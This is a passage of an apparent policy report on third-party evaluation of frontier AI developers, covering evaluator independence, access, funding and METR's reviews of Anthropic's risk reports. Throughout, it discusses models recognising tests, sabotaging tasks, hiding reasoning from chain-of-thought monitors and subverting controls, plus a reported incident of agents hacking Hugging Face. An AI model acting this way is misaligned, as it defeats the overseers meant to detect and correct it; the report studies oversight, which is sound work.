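The developer appoints the evaluators and normally pays for the evaluation. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, but it does not license or inspect the evaluators they hire. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. That power comes closest to a second check on the evaluators' work, because the developer would not appoint the experts.

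| Law or code | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
| California SB 813 (voluntary) | Company being assessed | Company being assessed | State agency, which can withdraw designation |
| Connecticut pilot (voluntary) | Company, from a state-approved list | Presumably the company | State, through approval |
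| FRONTIER AI Act (proposal) | Presumably the developer, from licensed organisations | Presumably the developer | Commerce Department, through licensing |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developer | Normally the developer | Nobody directly; the AI Office supervises developers |

None of these schemes clearly takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it leaves the company free to choose the most lenient of those that qualify. Credit rating agencies had official recognition too, and issuers still shopped among them.

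### An overseer for AI evaluators

Evaluators have begun to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. A standard like this lets an evaluator refuse bad terms without seeming difficult, and shows readers what to look for. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator can meet all its conditions and still use a poor test.

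Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Until such a body exists, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent studies of how good the audits are and publish the results.

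Kalkar and colleagues describe in more detail how an overseer could work. It would choose assessments to review at random, because the stakes were high, or in response to credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments while the overseer reviewed its status. The overseer would not evaluate AI models itself, because it would then be judging its competitors.

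They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. Without that option, an auditor in Illinois who was under pressure to reach a conclusion might resolve doubts in the developer's favor.

Inspecting a sample of assessments would be less effective than in accounting because there are so few AI evaluations. Suppose that one in five of an evaluator's assessments is seriously deficient. An overseer that inspected 64 of them, the number of audits the PCAOB inspects at each Big Four firm, would find about 13 deficient ones. If it inspected five, it would have a 33% chance of finding none. Finding one would also be weak evidence of a high deficiency rate, since an evaluator with a rate of only 5% would have at least one deficient assessment in a sample of five 23% of the time. An overseer would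 therefore need to examine most of the important assessments.

An overseer who only read an evaluator's files would also miss problems that the evaluator's tests failed to detect. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which give analysts samples whose correct answers are known. Where possible, the overseer would mix these into ordinary work so that the evaluator didn't know which cases were tests. For AI, the overseer could arrange for a developer to train a model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to deceive in certain situations, and see whether the evaluator found it.

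If evaluators found 12 of 20 planted flaws, readers could roughly estimate the detection probability, *d*, instead of guessing it. The estimate would be too high if planted flaws were easier to find than natural ones. The result would be less useful for estimating the reporting probability, *r*, because an evaluator loses nothing by reporting a flaw that the overseer planted.

The PCAOB is a nonprofit with its own fee income, but its recent history shows that the SEC can still replace its members and cut its budget. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect an AI overseer from political shifts and funding restrictions, and note that it need not be part of the government. Publishing the results of planted-flaw tests would be a better safeguard than legal independence alone. If evaluators caught a smaller share of the flaws while the overseer kept approving their work, outsiders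 would have evidence that the overseer's standards had slipped.

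## The terms on which AI evaluators now work

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so for now evaluators work on whatever terms they can negotiate with AI developers. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that each contract was different, outsiders rarely saw the terms, and developers could substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Several evaluators have since described their agreements in public, so readers can now compare who chooses the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator can see, how long it has, and who controls what it publishes.

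In all of these agreements, the developer chose the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms whether it hires an evaluator or only agrees to give one access. The agreements otherwise differ considerably.

### What evaluators can see

An evaluator with the same access to a released model as the public learns what the public could make it do. But if the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the information or a safeguard blocked the answer. The evaluator can find out by testing a version without safeguards. The raw chain of thought can then show whether the model was really trying or had noticed that it was in a test.

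A model's internals, the numerical activity that produces its answers, may reveal information that is missing from its written output, although researchers can so far decode only part of this activity. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, can show when an unwanted behavior began and what the developer was rewarding at the time.

Some dangers don't show up in the model. An evaluator needs company records and conversations with staff to find out whether a company's monitors cover all of its AI agents, or whether anyone acts on the alarms. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from its public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Even then, METR could only ask about things it had thought of. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the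 AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots."

Each kind of access raises the detection probability, *d*, by bringing different problems within reach:

| What the evaluator can use | Problems it could find | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, through the public interface | Failures that ordinary users could encounter | Abilities that safeguards block; unreleased models |
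| Version without safeguards | Dangerous abilities | Whether the model is holding back |
| Raw chain of thought | Signs that the model recognised a test or meant to mislead | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Internals and training checkpoints | Tendencies that training created, and when | How the company uses the model |
| Records of internal use and monitoring | Misbehaviour in real work | Incidents that nobody logged |
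| Documents and staff | Gaps between policy and practice | What staff don't know or won't say |

Evaluators gain little from access if they lack the skill or time to use it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access.

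Developers also have a security reason to limit what outsiders can take away. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses. This supports having evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as they now do at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't justify showing them less once they are there.

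### Models that recognise tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Late tests are also weaker if the model recognises them as tests. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

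A model that recognises tests could be much harder to catch misbehaving. Suppose a model sabotages one task in a hundred when it doesn't suspect a test. An evaluator who sets it 300 tasks has a 95% chance of catching it at least once if it suspects none of them. If the model recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 14%. The evaluator would then need about 6,000 tasks to get back to 95%, and adding tasks wouldn't help at all if the model recognised every test.

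Under those conditions, a clean result from 300 tasks is very weak evidence that the model is safe. An evaluator inside the company can look for the same sabotage in records of the model's ordinary work, where there was no test to recognise. It can also examine checkpoints from before the model learned to spot tests, and read the chain of thought for signs that the model suspected a test. All three require the developer's permission, and the first two require it well before release.

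### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. They place the best current practice at AAL-1, where the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about one system, and they consider AAL-1 a suitable baseline for advanced AI in general. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and considers risks across the whole company.

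AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At these levels, the auditor would take even less for granted and examine all relevant systems and company processes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that leading developers start pilots with auditors and governments.

The scale helps readers see what a clean report does not establish. A clean AAL-1 report means roughly that one system looked acceptable if the company's account of it was true. The levels rank audits by access and scepticism, but nobody has measured how many more problems an AAL-2 audit would find. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, and two work for a company that insures AI. All of these organisations could benefit from demand for deeper audits.

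### Anthropic's terms for METR

METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report took place under older terms. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. This is only partly reassuring, because readers never see vetoed reviews and so can't tell from the published ones how often companies use the veto.

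In the terms it announced on 15 October, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's published conclusions about safety, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes notes. Six METR staff now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and they can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

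Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the information to evaluators, who share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. METR has more access than Anthropic's other evaluators and broader rights to publish.

The new terms were first seriously tested three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

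That reason is plausible, but on this subject the facts that would help a rival are often those that would alarm the public. If AI is making Anthropic's researchers much faster, rivals and the public would both want to know how and by how much. A company that redacts only to protect its secrets can therefore still remove the most worrying evidence.

METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures protect readers, who would otherwise have mistaken a partial argument for a complete one. But readers still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so for now they have to trust its judgement about which one is right.

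### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems, soon after Anthropic had made a similar commitment. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the mechanisms that control them, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
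- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception.
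- Goodfire will use its tools for reading model internals to monitor and debug training runs.

METR can search one training run in depth with methods it chooses, so it may be more likely to find a problem there than a general review would be. But if it found no problems, that would be evidence only about that run, and OpenAI agreed to the choice of run.

OpenAI can ask all four organisations to redact confidential information or delay publication. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so a report delayed by three months will often describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

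*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more detailed rules from Apollo. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, even evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for this simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

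Under this rule, conversations with staff mostly serve as leads. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, that helps Apollo find the problem, but it needs the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before it can tell anyone. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it would lower the reporting probability, *r*, most for problems that left no written trace.

NPR also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably make an employee hesitate to report bad news about a manager. Von Arx also complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet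 exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. Transluce says there that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It has access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought, selected tests, and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

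Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, so the public won't learn of problems with those models through this assessment, however good the work. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. If Transluce finds a problem, OpenAI could therefore still act on it internally, but the public would have to trust the committee's response.

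These are the main differences between the agreements:

| Evaluator and developer | Subject and time | Access | Control over publication | Money and other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment, ongoing | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto; Anthropic can require some redactions | No fee; free use of models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model evaluation, with investment planned over five years | Less than METR's | Narrower rights than METR's | Large business partnership |
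| Apollo at OpenAI | Subversion of controls, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say | Earlier joint research |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run, then probably monitors | Checkpoints, records and monitoring data from that run | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | No fee; free use of models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests, six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and past records | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing |
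| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2 as Brundage and colleagues describe it. The OpenAI pilots provide a lot of non-public information but cover only particular models and tests, so they are closer to AAL-1. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but he thinks they clearly fall short of Altman's promise.

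### Conditions that evaluators want

Evaluators are in a weak position if each has to negotiate alone, because a developer can turn to whichever of them asks for least. Shared conditions make that harder. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, appeared on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. It sets out five conditions:

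1. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and have direct contact with the company's board. Developers should be able to redact only for a limited time and to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy.
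4. Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when their findings are unflattering.
5. Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI, which works with four organisations, comes closest to meeting the second condition and falls furthest short of the fifth. Anthropic gives METR much better access, but Accenture seems to fail the first condition outright. The fourth condition is the hardest for any developer to satisfy by contract, because a company can punish an evaluator without suing it, by not renewing the arrangement.

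Signatories include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so the letter partly lists what evaluators want for themselves. Most of the conditions would also make evaluators' reports more informative to outsiders.

METR has published its own principles and insists on being able to disclose redactions. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three investigations that developers could let METR carry out. METR would study a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. It would also examine whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Because METR has published these questions in advance, readers can more easily see which ones a developer has declined to let it investigate.

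### METR's independence

METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments and evaluations. It relies on donations, and it told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator whose donors worry about AI still has some reason to find serious risks.

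METR still depends on developers for access to models. It produced 12 of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test their released models, but it would lose access to the systems it most wants to study.

METR has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a developer that cut it off would not put it out of work. Because METR is a partner of the UK AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office, that developer might also have to explain the decision to governments.

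METR's social ties may be harder to manage than its finances. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, who found similar ties among many current evaluators and warned of an ideological "monoculture". Shared assumptions lower *d* as well as *r*, since an evaluator who thinks about risk exactly as the company does will probably overlook the same things.

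Gyges goes further and argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic. Gyges's essay responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had named METR as a possible embedded evaluator and compared the role to that of supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR isn't independent, has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks that by the same standard METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

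Anthropic gave up its veto a month after the essay appeared, which answers part of the complaint about authority. METR's behaviour since then also counts against the idea that it protects Anthropic. NPR reports that METR's November assessment prompted concern about how close leading developers are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. An evaluator that wanted to please its host would hardly have published the assessment in that form. Friendship could still soften METR's conclusions, since nobody has compared its staff who have such ties with those who don't.

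Gyges's points about staff and powers are stronger. Six people can't watch a whole company, so they have to choose what to look at and will miss things elsewhere. METR also lacks a bank supervisor's power to order changes in conduct and can only publish. Publishing helps readers judge Anthropic's risks by making them more visible, but someone else has to act on the findings, as with Gujarat's audits.

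### Evaluators with commercial ties

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest because of its billion-dollar partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic itself wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic for its survival, just as Andersen did not need Enron, but the people who run the partnership may well depend on its success. Accenture's favourable opinion of an Anthropic model therefore deserves less weight than METR's, though an unfavourable one from Accenture would be striking.

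Goodfire's work for OpenAI is hard to call an evaluation in the same sense. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. The refusal counts in favour of its independence. But a company that has had such an offer may hope for another, and its staff would know that a public quarrel with OpenAI could hurt them.

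Apollo and Transluce have weaker ties. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several studies, including stress tests of the company's training against scheming, and is now assessing related parts of OpenAI's work. That experience should help it find problems, though it may be reluctant to overturn conclusions it helped to reach. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but it hopes to do a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027. OpenAI will decide whether to grant that access after seeing how the pilot goes. OpenAI's rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods can limit staff moves between evaluator and developer, but they can't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back.

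Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face. Hugging Face has already been the victim of another developer's AI agents, so it would have little sympathy for lax controls. But it hosts openly available models that compete with Anthropic's, which might lead readers to discount its criticism a little.

### Other ways to pay

Free evaluation by nonprofits can't expand indefinitely, and fees from developers create the problems seen in auditing and credit ratings. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that would instead collect fees in advance, on a sliding scale. A levy of only 0.1% on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million, enough to fund two of METR's main lines of work, based on the figure METR gave donors.

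Evaluators would bid for each assignment by submitting a plan that set out the question, the methods and the access they needed. The fund's administrator would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing costs. If several evaluators qualified, it could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for following the plan and delivering the evidence, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This would deal with bias towards both leniency and alarm.

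Part of the money would form a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could block its use. This reserve is the element most like Gujarat's back-checks, and probably the most valuable one.

Several existing arrangements show what such a fund could get right or wrong:

- American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that fund the regulator's review of their products. The fees are compulsory, so a company can't stop paying when it dislikes a decision.
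- Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on content. Meta can't take the money back, but the board depends on it for more.
- The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US government and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee the research and review it, independently of the sponsors.

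A voluntary AI fund would resemble Meta's trust, and developers could stop replenishing it once its reports became inconvenient. A compulsory fund would need legislation and would concentrate power in its administrator, whom developers and politicians would both want to influence. Two of the proposal's four authors work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company, and might gain if it were adopted.

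Insurers could also pay for evaluations. An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to want accurate evaluations. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover.

This should work better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $500 million one, so it has no reason to pay for research into the difference. Insurers may also keep what they learn to themselves, since it helps them set prices. The public would then benefit only if the premiums became known or the insurer made the developer fix something.

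### Evidence and verdicts

Better payment and access would make evaluators' conclusions more trustworthy, but Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the field currently puts too much emphasis on conclusions. She finds companies' safety claims too vague to verify and points out that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather evaluators worked like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

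Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they would no longer have to rely on the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which social and legal obstacles seldom let them do privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less than its employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators themselves, making it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly one.

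The last benefit addresses a problem that payment reforms don't solve. Even a completely independent evaluator can be wrong, and a reader who sees only its verdict can't tell. Two experts who disagree can at least find out why if they can see the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues reach a similar position from the legal side, arguing that evaluations should supply evidence to regulators, courts and insurers, who would then decide how to act on it.

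Developers own much of the evidence. Cotra wants competitors to learn from published details, while Anthropic redacted METR's November report to avoid accelerating them. Some details would help a rival make its models safer and others would only make them more capable, but one document can easily contain both. Anthropic can reasonably argue that a trusted evaluator's conclusion is better than nothing when the evidence must stay secret. That argument is weakest when experts who have seen the evidence are unsure how to interpret it, as METR and Anthropic both were in November.

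Cotra accepts that limited staff and redactions will keep evaluators from publishing everything. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it described its methods in an appendix but didn't release its code or prompts. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. Such a reader could challenge METR's reasoning but would struggle to repeat its analysis exactly.

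## Where outside and developer findings on AI have differed

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In all five, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it also found mistakes in the reports, rejected some of their reasoning, and once led Anthropic to discover that one of its statements was probably wrong.

An outside evaluator may reveal a fact that the developer lacked or had got wrong, or may interpret the same facts differently. The two may also reach the same conclusion, but with the outsider relying on other evidence because the developer's doesn't support it. A corrected fact is useful to every reader, while the value of a different interpretation depends on the evaluator's judgement.

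### An answer that changed when METR asked about it

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not entirely negligible. A model might, for example, corrupt the training of its successors. The report covered the models in use in the summer of 2025, chiefly Claude Opus 4.

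In its sabotage risk report, Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, so people reading its chain of thought would probably notice a plot. This is less reassuring if training has punished the model for writing down bad intentions, because it may have learned to leave them out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including some about this kind of training. Anthropic answered that training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

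Anthropic found this mistake after a question from METR prompted it to check. Anthropic could have checked before it first answered.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor objections. The published version listed 3 and 9, some of them new, so at least half of the original objections were gone before publication, many because Anthropic had improved its report. Counting the objections in a published review will therefore underestimate how much the two sides disagreed at first.

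The main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad aims and to recognise tests without ever spelling out either. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because it had experience with earlier models and Opus 4's abilities were limited.

METR couldn't check everything Anthropic told it. Anthropic let it interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, which is a good way to catch a false statement, but METR did only one such interview before it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

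### Agreement on other evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic made much the same claim about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR had two large objections. First, although Anthropic's tests had found no sign of dangerous goals, the model might have recognised that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of. Second, Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. METR said it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment.

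In private correspondence, Anthropic supplied more information that led METR to drop or downgrade some objections. But Anthropic also revealed problems with an experiment on how well the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported, so the correction made it seem slightly less dangerous. METR nevertheless became slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. That seems right, since any error, even one that exaggerates a danger, is a sign that other errors could be hiding dangers.

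In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

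METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several weaknesses in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which would be alarming, or at 1%. Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and wrote that they had either had another threshold in mind or thought less of the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted the missing answer as a negative one.

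The miscount hardly matters, since fifteen employees out of sixteen are nearly as good as sixteen. The follow-up matters more, because a company that rechecks only the unwelcome answers will mostly move the result in its own favour. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. METR's agreement was therefore worth more than a second opinion on the survey would have been. Anthropic was about to correct its description of the survey, so METR also published an updated review without its objection to that description.

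METR's other major objection was that Anthropic's reasoning ruled out only the full automation of AI research. A model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research would fall short of full automation, but it could still speed up research dramatically. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had a new threshold for automated research, although METR's objection may not have been the reason.

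### Low risk because the models weren't capable enough

METR's own evidence about the limits of models was also getting weaker. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic, as outside evaluators must when their own tests are no longer hard enough.

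In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models with harmful aims or habits) from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter), which had made the company less confident about chemical and biological risks. An outsider without the company's records could hardly have found that gap.

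In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder misalignment. It listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, as METR had argued in both of its earlier reviews of sabotage risk.

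Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

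The disagreement over why a model is safe matters because some reasons are more likely than others to apply to its successor. A more capable model trained in the same way may keep its predecessor's good aims, and so may be safe too. But if the current model is safe only because it can't do enough damage, that is little evidence that the next one, which may be only months away, will be safe.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

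In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the version that METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

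METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra's stronger view that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. The two sides were looking at almost the same number, but the public report didn't show how close Anthropic thought it was to 2, or that it might already have passed 2.

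METR published this review alongside its own, much larger investigation of the same question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. They had scores for unreleased models but, Brinsa reports, didn't ask to try the models.

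Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had managed between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence they could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks:

| How METR measured the speedup since October 2025 | Result |
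|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that included models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.1 times, there would be almost nothing to explain, so the published data alone can't settle the matter. METR also guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

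In this case, Anthropic was not clearly more complacent than METR. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in a system card six weeks earlier, while METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The findings seem to have moved METR's team towards what people inside Anthropic already believed.

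Anthropic's heavy redactions removed some of the main intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Losing the details on bottlenecks is serious because bottlenecks help determine whether research will keep accelerating or level off. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish, which may be true, but the public can't test it.

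Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic had no bad finding by METR to hide. A cancelled check still deserves some suspicion, as does a test that disappears from a company's reports.

### Four companies in one report

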